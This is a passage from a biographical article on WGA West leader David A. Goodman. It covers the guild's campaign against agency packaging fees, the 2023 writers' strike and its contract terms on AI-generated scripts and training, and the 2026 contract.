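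Goodman conceded the point about saving the commission but thought writers lost more in raises that nobody fought for. He also replied that UTA had lumped showrunners together with junior writers, and that packaging was too common for anyone to know what pay would be without it. The second reply is good, but it also weakens the guild's own evidence. The guild blamed packaging for a 23% fall in the median weekly pay of television writer-producers between 2014 and 2016. Packaging was decades old, so it can't easily explain such a sudden drop, and Goodman himself mentioned that many writers were trying to live on shorter seasons.

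Goodman estimated that the first 3% alone brought the agencies more than $150 million a year. If he was right, packaging earned them more than the commissions it replaced, which were $110 million by the agencies' figures, even before they took any share of the profits.

### The vote and the mass firing

Ending the 1976 agreement between writers and agents required a year's notice, which the guilds gave on April 6, 2018. If talks failed, they planned to impose a code of conduct that banned packaging fees and agency-owned production companies. Agencies that refused to sign it would no longer be allowed to represent members. Unions in the major professional sports already regulated agents this way.

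Goodman told members in February that he had asked himself whether the guild was making a power grab and had decided that it was, "a necessary, proper and fair power grab". He also said that the main reason for the plan was money, and that most agents at the big firms sincerely believed they were doing a good job. Members approved the code by 7,882 votes to 392, or 95.3%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild votes overwhelmingly for code of conduct limiting talent agency practices* (2019).

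The code took effect on April 13, 2019, after a six-day extension produced no deal. The four largest agencies, WME, CAA, UTA and ICM Partners, refused to sign. On April 22 the guild delivered termination letters from more than 7,000 members, according to WGA West's chronology, *WGA-Agency Campaign* (2022).

The letters, which the guild required each member to sign, caused trouble for Goodman because the guild had told members that nobody would have to fire an agent individually. In *A Message From WGAW President David A. Goodman* (2019), he explained that individual terminations gave writers the best protection in a later dispute over commissions, and that delivering the letters together kept the action collective. He apologized for not having made this clear.

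Talks with the ATA went badly. In April the agencies offered writers 1% of the agencies' share of the profits from packaged shows, and in June they offered 2%. In his *Agency Campaign Update Text* (2019), Goodman rejected profit sharing at any percentage. He argued that it would still give agents no reason to seek higher pay for their clients, and that writers would end up hoping for their agents to make more. He also could not see how to divide the money fairly, for example between a writer fired after ten episodes and one who stayed for the whole run.

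On June 19 he announced that the guild would stop bargaining with the ATA and approach nine agencies separately. He had predicted in February that the agencies' competition for talent would be their weakness. Smaller firms depended less on packaging fees and could gain clients by signing first. The mid-sized agency Verve had already signed in May.

The guild and a group of writers sued the four largest agencies on April 17, claiming that packaging fees breached the agents' duty to their clients and were illegal kickbacks. WME, UTA and CAA sued the guild under antitrust law that summer, and in August the guild moved its claims to federal court.

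### The 2019 election

Phyllis Nagy, who wrote the film *Carol*, ran against Goodman that summer. She credited the leaders with exposing abuses by the agencies but said there was "no plan to resolve" the dispute, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Screenwriter Phyllis Nagy runs for president of WGA West, citing stalled negotiations* (2019). She wanted to resume negotiations with the ATA and reach a deal "before careers disappear". Hundreds of writers, including Shonda Rhimes, the creator of *Grey's Anatomy*, signed a letter of concern about the lawsuits. John Wells, a former guild president, thought the union should concentrate on streaming.

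Goodman replied that the agencies were the ones refusing to bargain, because they hoped to keep the status quo by dividing the members. August, a member of the negotiating committee, argued in *The Myth of “No Negotiation”* (2019) that talks with individual agencies had never stopped, and that Nagy had not said what she would do once negotiations with the ATA resumed. He admitted that none of the four largest agencies had signed.

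Goodman won by 4,395 votes to 1,282, and no dissident won a seat. WGA West's *Writers Guild of America West Announces 2019 Officers and Board Of Directors* (2019) gives the turnout as 58%, with 5,809 ballots, more than double the previous record. In the Los Angeles Times' *WGA West President David Goodman easily reelected as union spars*, Goodman called the election a referendum on his tactics, and the turnout and margin support that view. The result showed that members were willing to continue the dispute, although nobody could yet know whether the largest agencies would give in.

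The election campaign delayed negotiations. Goodman told members afterward, in his *Status Report from Newly Re-elected WGAW Prez David A. Goodman* (2019), that many agencies had refused to negotiate until they saw the result.

### The settlements

Three more mid-sized agencies, Gersh, APA and Paradigm, signed between January and March 2020. Gersh had represented more than 500 members, and its agreement allowed packaging to continue until July 2021. Agencies that had already signed could adopt the same terms, so they lost little by signing early.

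In April 2020 a federal judge dismissed the guild's racketeering claims and part of its price-fixing case. Frankfurt Kurnit's *“Packaging Fees” Dispute* (2020), a law firm's summary, lists the surviving claims, including a price-fixing claim under California law and writers' claims that agents had breached their duty. The agencies' antitrust case was also heading for trial. UTA settled on July 15, 2020, ICM on August 5, CAA on December 16 and WME on February 5, 2021. The settlements ended the lawsuits, and no court decided whether packaging fees were legal.

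The pandemic probably helped the guild. It shut down production and cut the agencies' income, and they laid off thousands of people, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Reaches Deal With WME to Eliminate Packaging Fees in Hollywood*. Many agents who represented writers left for firms that had signed or for management companies. Goodman conceded in TheWrap's *WGA President Says Pandemic ‘Sped Up’ Packaging Fee Victory* that the pandemic might have sped up the talks, but said the strategy had always relied on agencies being unable to afford to leave the writer business. Both explanations may be right, since mid-sized agencies began signing before the shutdown and the four largest signed only after it.

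The final terms gave the guild most of what it had asked for:

- **Pay:** Agencies went back to a 10% commission. Packaging fees ended on June 30, 2022, and until then an agency needed the consent of the writer whose project it was packaging.
- **Production:** An agency and its owners could hold no more than 20% of a production company. CAA put its studio, wiip, into a blind trust for sale, and a retired judge monitored WME's sale of its own.
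- **Information:** Agencies agreed to send the guild writers' contracts and invoices, so that it could pursue late pay and unpaid work.

Goodman told members in 2019 that no meaningful compromise was possible on a conflict of interest, but the guild went on to make several. It had wanted to ban agency-owned producers outright and accepted less. It had also wanted to end packaging at once, and its only concession on packaging fees was to allow more time. The guild had asked for access to the agencies' books as well, but TheWrap's *Inside UTA's Writers Guild Deal* reports that under the UTA deal a writer could stop the agency from sharing even a contract.

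### The 2020 contract

The MBA came up for renewal during the agency dispute. Nagy's supporters had worried that writers without agents would bargain from a weak position, while Goodman had argued that the fight proved the guild's strength. The pandemic made it impossible to tell who was right, because production had closed and a strike threat meant little. August recalled on Scriptnotes that the leverage "just disappeared".

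The guilds won paid family leave, which Keyser considered a huge achievement. The new contract, which ran from May 2, 2020 to May 1, 2023, put off most of the argument over streaming pay for another three years. Keyser thought the delay made that argument harder, because employers tend to treat terms that have been in a contract for several rounds as settled.

### Goodman's part and the cost to writers

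David Young, the WGA West's executive director, was the lead negotiator with the agencies and in the 2020 contract talks. Keyser, Stiehm and David Shore, the creator of *House*, co-chaired the agency committee. Goodman belonged to the agency and contract negotiating committees only by virtue of his office, according to WGA East's *Agency Campaign Update* (2021) and *Negotiating Committee*. The board and the agency committee ordered writers to fire their agents after the members' vote, though some press coverage said Goodman had personally given the order.

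Goodman's part was mostly public. He presented the plan to members, defended it when it changed and took responsibility for the confusion over the letters. He also had to win an election on the plan. Keyser, who was not a neutral witness, called him "remarkable in that struggle" and compared him, half seriously, to Lincoln running for office during a war. It is harder to say how much of the strategy was Goodman's, because his speeches presented the decisions as the committee's.

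In his 2019 endorsement of Goodman, August recalled telling him that late-night shows were asking applicants for sample material that amounted to free work. Goodman brought together showrunners and writers from those shows to agree on better practices, though he had never campaigned on the issue.

Writers could keep working during the dispute, unlike in a strike, but some went without representation for 21 months. Goodman acknowledged in June 2019 that some felt at a disadvantage without their agents. The guild set up an online hub where writers could submit work directly, with more than 600 producers and companies registered at its launch. Members organized mixers and shared lists of people looking for jobs. Goodman said that scripts were being read and jobs filled, but he gave no figures for writers who had lost work. Newcomers with few contacts probably had the most to lose. Writers on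 shows that would once have been packaged had to start paying commissions again, so they benefited financially only if their agents won them better pay.

In March 2021, Goodman and Young discussed the victory with the journalist Kim Masters in *Writers Guild leaders David Young and David Goodman share how they won* (2021). Young expected the next fight to be over streaming, particularly the viewing figures that Netflix would not share. Asked about a possible strike, Goodman said it was up to the members. His second term ended that September, and Stiehm succeeded him.

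## Co-chairing the 2023 contract negotiation, and his views on AI

In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, the two guilds chose Goodman and Chris Keyser to lead the committee that would negotiate the next MBA. Goodman had been out of office for a little over a year. TheWrap's *WGA Taps David A. Goodman, Chris Keyser to Co-Chair 2023 Negotiating Committee* predicted that talks about pay for streaming work, which the pandemic had postponed in 2020, would be contentious, but it did not mention AI.

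### The committee and its demands

According to the WGA, the committee had 24 members, including John August, *The Wire* creator David Simon and *The Good Place* creator Mike Schur. Six guild officers joined them. David Young was due to be chief negotiator again, but Ellen Stutzman, also on the guild's staff, took over from him.

Keyser was the main speaker. He told Scriptnotes that his first speech to members went through 22 drafts, with notes from the whole committee. He said Goodman was among those who told him when his language went too far. Goodman also spoke at members' meetings, where he joked that a studio chief had told Keyser to stop with the speeches.

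The demands came from a survey that almost 7,000 members answered. Most concerned the effects of streaming. Seasons had become shorter, and some studios were hiring "mini-rooms" of three or four writers. Half of television writers were working for the union minimum, up from a third in the 2013–14 season, according to Brookings. The guild wanted a minimum number of writers on each series, guaranteed weeks of work, and a residual that rose with a program's audience. It also asked for a second paid draft for lower-paid screenwriters and minimum pay for comedy-variety shows on streaming services.

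Keyser thought such a long list was risky, because the studios would look for the point at which members would no longer fight for the rest. He had argued for a shorter list in 2017. This time the committee decided it could not leave out any group of writers.

### How AI became a strike issue

Goodman told Brookings that AI went from "nobody talking about it to everyone talking about it". In late winter and early spring, writers started casually trying ChatGPT and were impressed. Some then wondered whether a better version could write scripts good enough for studios to cut writers out. He said the people working on ChatGPT added to this worry by boasting about how much better the next version would be. It hardly mattered whether any of this could happen soon, because writers had already imagined it.

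The guild was somewhat better prepared than this suggests. August writes that a WGA West board committee studied the technology and recommended the proposal the guild took into the talks. But he recalled on Scriptnotes that AI was a "tiny little footnote" to the demands, and that other committee members asked whether they were really going to talk about it. A few people seem to have taken AI seriously before most writers did.

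The guild proposed that AI could not write or rewrite literary material, the contract's term for the scripts, stories and other writing that earn a writer pay and credit. It also proposed that companies could not use AI output as source material or train AI on writers' work. The AMPTP rejected these proposals and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. According to August, the studios' side said during negotiations that the technology was new and that they did not want to limit their future use of it. Federal labor law allowed them to refuse to bargain on the subject because it treats the choice of technology as a management decision.

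The AMPTP explained the studios' position more fully in *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023). It said writers wanted to use AI themselves without changing how the guild determined credits, which was complicated because nobody could copyright AI material. It also pointed out that the existing contract defined a writer as a person. That was a reasonable answer to the fear that a machine would get a writing credit, but it did not settle what a studio would have to pay a person to rewrite a machine's draft.

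Goodman said the guild's leaders had regarded AI as a future danger until the studios refused to bargain over it. Keyser called the refusal "a huge mistake on the companies' part". The refusal frightened members and fitted their other complaints about studios wanting more work from fewer writers.

The studios also called the staffing proposal a "hiring quota" that would force shows to employ writers they did not need, and noted that some series have a single writer. They said the 2020 contract had already raised streaming residuals by 46% and that many writers had only just started to receive the increase. They also objected to counting foreign subscribers the same as American ones, since subscriptions cost less in many countries.

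### The strike and the August offer

Talks began on March 20, according to LMU's *Technology*, and members voted almost unanimously to authorize a strike. When the talks broke down on May 1, Goodman and Keyser led the committee in calling a strike, which began the next day. In a chart of the two sides' positions, WGA (2023) valued the guild's proposals at $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million. The AMPTP disputed the guild's arithmetic and valued its offer on minimum pay alone at about $97 million, compared with the guild's figure of $41 million.

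Keyser believed that the studios had planned to settle with the directors and actors first, then return to an isolated writers' guild. The directors did make a deal, but the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike on July 13. Writers and actors had not been on strike together since 1960. The strike was hard on writers with little money. Leah Folta, a television story editor, told Brookings that she was running out of savings and faced losing her health insurance. An anonymous studio executive told the press that the plan was to wait until union members started losing their homes, which made the strikers more determined. In an August Gallup poll, 72% of the public sided with the writers and 19% with the studios.

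The AMPTP made a new offer on August 11. Eleven days later the committee met four studio chiefs: Bob Iger of Disney, Donna Langley of NBCUniversal, Ted Sarandos of Netflix and David Zaslav of Warner Bros. Discovery. In WGA's *Negotiations Update* (2023), the committee told members that it had come to bargain but received a lecture on how good the offer was. Less than twenty minutes after the writers left, the AMPTP published the offer.

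Goodman thought the studios had meant to use it "as a cudgel to try to divide leadership from the membership". He said so in TheWrap's *WGA’s Chris Keyser and David Goodman*, a joint interview after the strike, and added that the studios had not understood what the strike was about. The leaders had warned members for months to expect a bad offer and attacks on their leadership, so the tactic surprised few people.

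The offer was still a large improvement. AMPTP (2023) described the pay increase as the highest for writers in 35 years, and the package included most of the AI protections that ended up in the contract. In a separate statement, AMPTP said the two sides were close on AI and the guild had not identified any remaining gaps. But in its August 24 memo, quoted in TheWrap's *WGA*, the guild said the studios still refused to regulate the use of writers' work to train AI. The guild acknowledged movement on AI in general. It was harsher about the staffing terms, which it said had too many loopholes to list, and about streaming data, which six guild employees could study but not share with the writers concerned.

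### The September deal

On September 13 Keyser phoned Zaslav, who left a New York dinner for the CNN anchor Christiane Amanpour to take the call, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). TheWrap's *5 Days to End the Strike* reports that they agreed to stop arguing about which side should make the next offer. Goodman was on several of Keyser's calls with studio chiefs. He said the executives gave no specifics but signaled that they had a new proposal on streaming, something they had said they would never offer.

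The same four chiefs came to the AMPTP's headquarters on September 20. Goodman thought their proposal that day effectively secured a deal, though the two sides needed until Sunday night to finish it. The strike ended at 12:01 a.m. on September 27, after 148 days, and members ratified the contract in October.

The table compares the main positions, taken from the guild's chart and the AMPTP's August summary.

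| | Guild's proposal, May 1 | Studios' offer, May 1 | Studios' offer, August 11 | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual raises in most minimums | 6%, 5%, 5% | 4%, 3%, 2% | 5%, 4%, 3.5% | 5%, 4%, 3.5% |
| Writers on a ten-episode streaming series | 8 | No minimum | Showrunner may choose at least 2 others | 5, unless one writer writes every episode |
| Pay linked to streaming audience | New residual | None | None, but some viewing data | Bonus of 50% of the residual for the most-watched programs |
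| AI-written text | Banned as literary or source material | Annual meetings | No effect on writers' pay or credit | No effect on writers' pay or credit |
| Training AI on writers' work | Banned | Annual meetings | No limit | Both sides reserve their rights |

The writers therefore gained much more on staffing and streaming than on AI by holding out after the August offer. The exception for a show with one writer also addressed one of the studios' better objections. The streaming bonus was worth $16,415 for a one-hour episode, and a program had to reach 20% of a service's American subscribers within 90 days to qualify.

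The raises did not change after August. They matched those in the directors' contract, because the AMPTP uses pattern bargaining, in which the terms agreed with one union become the template for the others. Goodman told TheWrap that the guild had rejected this strategy but "couldn't completely overthrow it".

Goodman told NPR (2023) that the studio heads came to the table because two unions were on strike with no end in sight, and that they then found the writers' demands affordable. The figures support his account: the guild valued the contract at $233 million a year across all the companies, while Warner Bros. Discovery alone expected the strike to cost it $300 million to $500 million in 2023. But the studios also had to consider what other unions would ask for next, so the writers' deal could cost them more than the guild's estimate.

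### What the contract says about AI

Under Article 72 of the contract, which WGA (2023) published in full, AI is not a person, so it can't be a writer and the text it produces is not literary material. A studio may still generate a script with AI, but it can't use that script to reduce a writer's pay or credit. The line in the guild's summary for members that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material" is easy to misread as a ban on generating scripts.

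If a studio generates a screenplay with AI and hires a writer to rewrite it, the studio must tell the writer that AI produced the draft. It must also pay at least the minimum for a new screenplay, plus the supplement for a writer who starts without assigned material. A rewrite would normally pay just over a quarter of the minimum for an original screenplay, according to Brookings, so the AI draft saves the studio little. The draft doesn't affect the writer's credit or separated rights, which are rights that the author of an original script keeps, such as the right to publish it as a book. If the studio later hires a second writer to revise the first writer's version, the ordinary rewrite rules apply.

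These terms cover only AI text that nobody has published or exploited. A studio could avoid them by publishing an AI-written story and then hiring someone to adapt it, so the companies also agreed not to publish AI text for that purpose.

A studio can't require a writer to write with ChatGPT, though it can require the use of plagiarism-checking software. Writers who want to use AI need the studio's consent and have to follow its policies, but the resulting script still counts as their own literary material. The contract therefore lets writers refuse to use AI but doesn't guarantee that they can use it, although Brookings describes whether and how to use AI as up to the writer.

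The studios had their own reason to keep using human writers. The US Copyright Office holds that copyright protects only human work, so a studio might have little copyright in a script without a human author. Keyser said the AI discussions with individual executives were easier than some other discussions, but that the legal language was hard to settle and took a lot of time at the end.

The guild did not get the ban on AI training it had proposed, but Article 72 leaves writers and the guild free to argue that training AI on a script violates rights the writer has kept. In the joint interview, Keyser explained that studios own the copyright in the scripts, writers have contractual rights in them, and nobody had worked out what happens when the two conflict. He expected the guild and the studios to be on the same side against outside companies such as OpenAI. The studios also agreed to meet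 the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss how they use AI.

Barry Diller, chairman of the media company IAC, said the guild had ended up with "a paragraph that protected nothing from no one" (Fortune, 2023). He understated the value of the rules on pay, which remove much of the financial reason to replace a first draft, but he was closer to the truth on training. Robert D. Atkinson, president of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, objected instead that limiting AI is unproductive. His objection applies better to the guild's original proposal than to the contract, which lets both studios and writers use AI.

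### Goodman's view of AI

Goodman spoke to Brookings sometime between November 2023 and January 2024, when AI could already produce a whole script but not a good one. But he said he saw no limits to what the technology might do in the long term, and expected that it could eventually generate scripts that seemed original. He admitted that he found this hard to imagine, but said he had enough experience to know that didn't make it impossible.

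He was just as pessimistic about the studios, saying, "As soon as the companies can get rid of writers, they will." He thought talented people had been able to speak to the world through corporations because work that connected with an audience also happened to make money. He called this a gift and thought AI threatened it. He also said the prospect fed an insecurity he already had, partly because of his childhood. He half expected somebody to tell him he could no longer make a living from his imagination.

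Goodman believed good writing has a "soul" that would be lost if a computer did the work, though he worried about sounding "mushy". This is hard to reconcile with his prediction about the technology. If AI scripts come to seem original, audiences may not notice anything missing, and the studios would have little commercial reason to care. He didn't say how anyone would detect the loss. His point is stronger as a claim about what people should value in a story than as a reason to expect human scripts to keep selling.

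The more hopeful view is that AI can help writers. Brookings suggests that they might use it to brainstorm plots, do research, write outlines or get through tedious summaries. But it also cites a 2023 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, who found that AI improved the work of less creative writers and made no measurable difference to the most creative ones. An established writer like Goodman might gain little from it and face more competition. Raphael Bob-Waksberg, the creator of *BoJack Horseman*, said he would find the technology interesting if it gave artists more power, but he didn't trust the companies to use it that way.

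Bob-Waksberg also argued that writers had to get protections while studios still needed them. Goodman's prediction makes that argument more urgent and exposes a gap in the contract he had just negotiated. He most feared a studio that hires no writers, and the contract's rules on pay, credit and disclosure apply only once a studio has hired one. The staffing minimums give television writers some protection against this, but they don't cover films.

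### The Morgan Cox Award and the 2026 contract

In March 2024 the WGA West named Goodman and Keyser joint winners of its Morgan Cox Award for service to the guild. WGA (2024) credits them with leading the decision to strike and calls them instrumental in the talks with the chief executives. The guild was praising its own campaign, but the two men's account of the calls in TheWrap supports the claim about their role in the talks.

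Keyser's hope that the guild and the studios would unite against outside AI companies lasted about a year. In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney and Netflix, about what it called the theft of writers' work to train AI. According to Written By, the studios owned the copyrights and had done nothing, so the guild urged them to "come off the sidelines". WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* also lists the guild's court briefs supporting Reuters against the legal research company Ross Intelligence in 2025, and *The New York Times* against Microsoft and OpenAI in October 2026.

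The guild was less worried about the studios' own use of AI. Written By reports that the guild had met with every major studio and had seen no evidence that they were generating scripts or assigning writers to work on AI material. This doesn't prove that the contract was responsible, since the copyright problem gave the studios another reason to avoid using AI in these ways.

Neither Goodman nor Keyser was on the committee for the next negotiation, whose members WGA (2025) announced that November. August and Danielle Sanchez-Witzel, who had both served on the 2023 committee, were the co-chairs. Danny Tolli, another of the writers who had talked to Brookings about AI, also joined. The two sides reached a deal in April 2026 after about three weeks, a surprise according to Fortune (2026). The guild mainly wanted to rescue its health plan, and it got at least $321 million in additional funding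 in return for higher costs to members. The contract runs for four years, until May 1, 2030, and ended a cycle of three-year contracts that went back to the 1940s.

The new contract kept the 2023 AI terms and made one main addition, according to the WGA's summary. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system now has to notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the license, including payment for writers. The studios would not agree to a set payment because none of them was about to make such a deal, people familiar with the talks told TheWrap (*Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*). A partnership between Disney and OpenAI had recently collapsed when OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the summary fairly light on AI.

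Notice gives the guild a chance to ask for money but no power to stop a license. It also doesn't obviously apply to a studio that trains its own model on scripts it already owns, a case Keyser called unclear in 2023.
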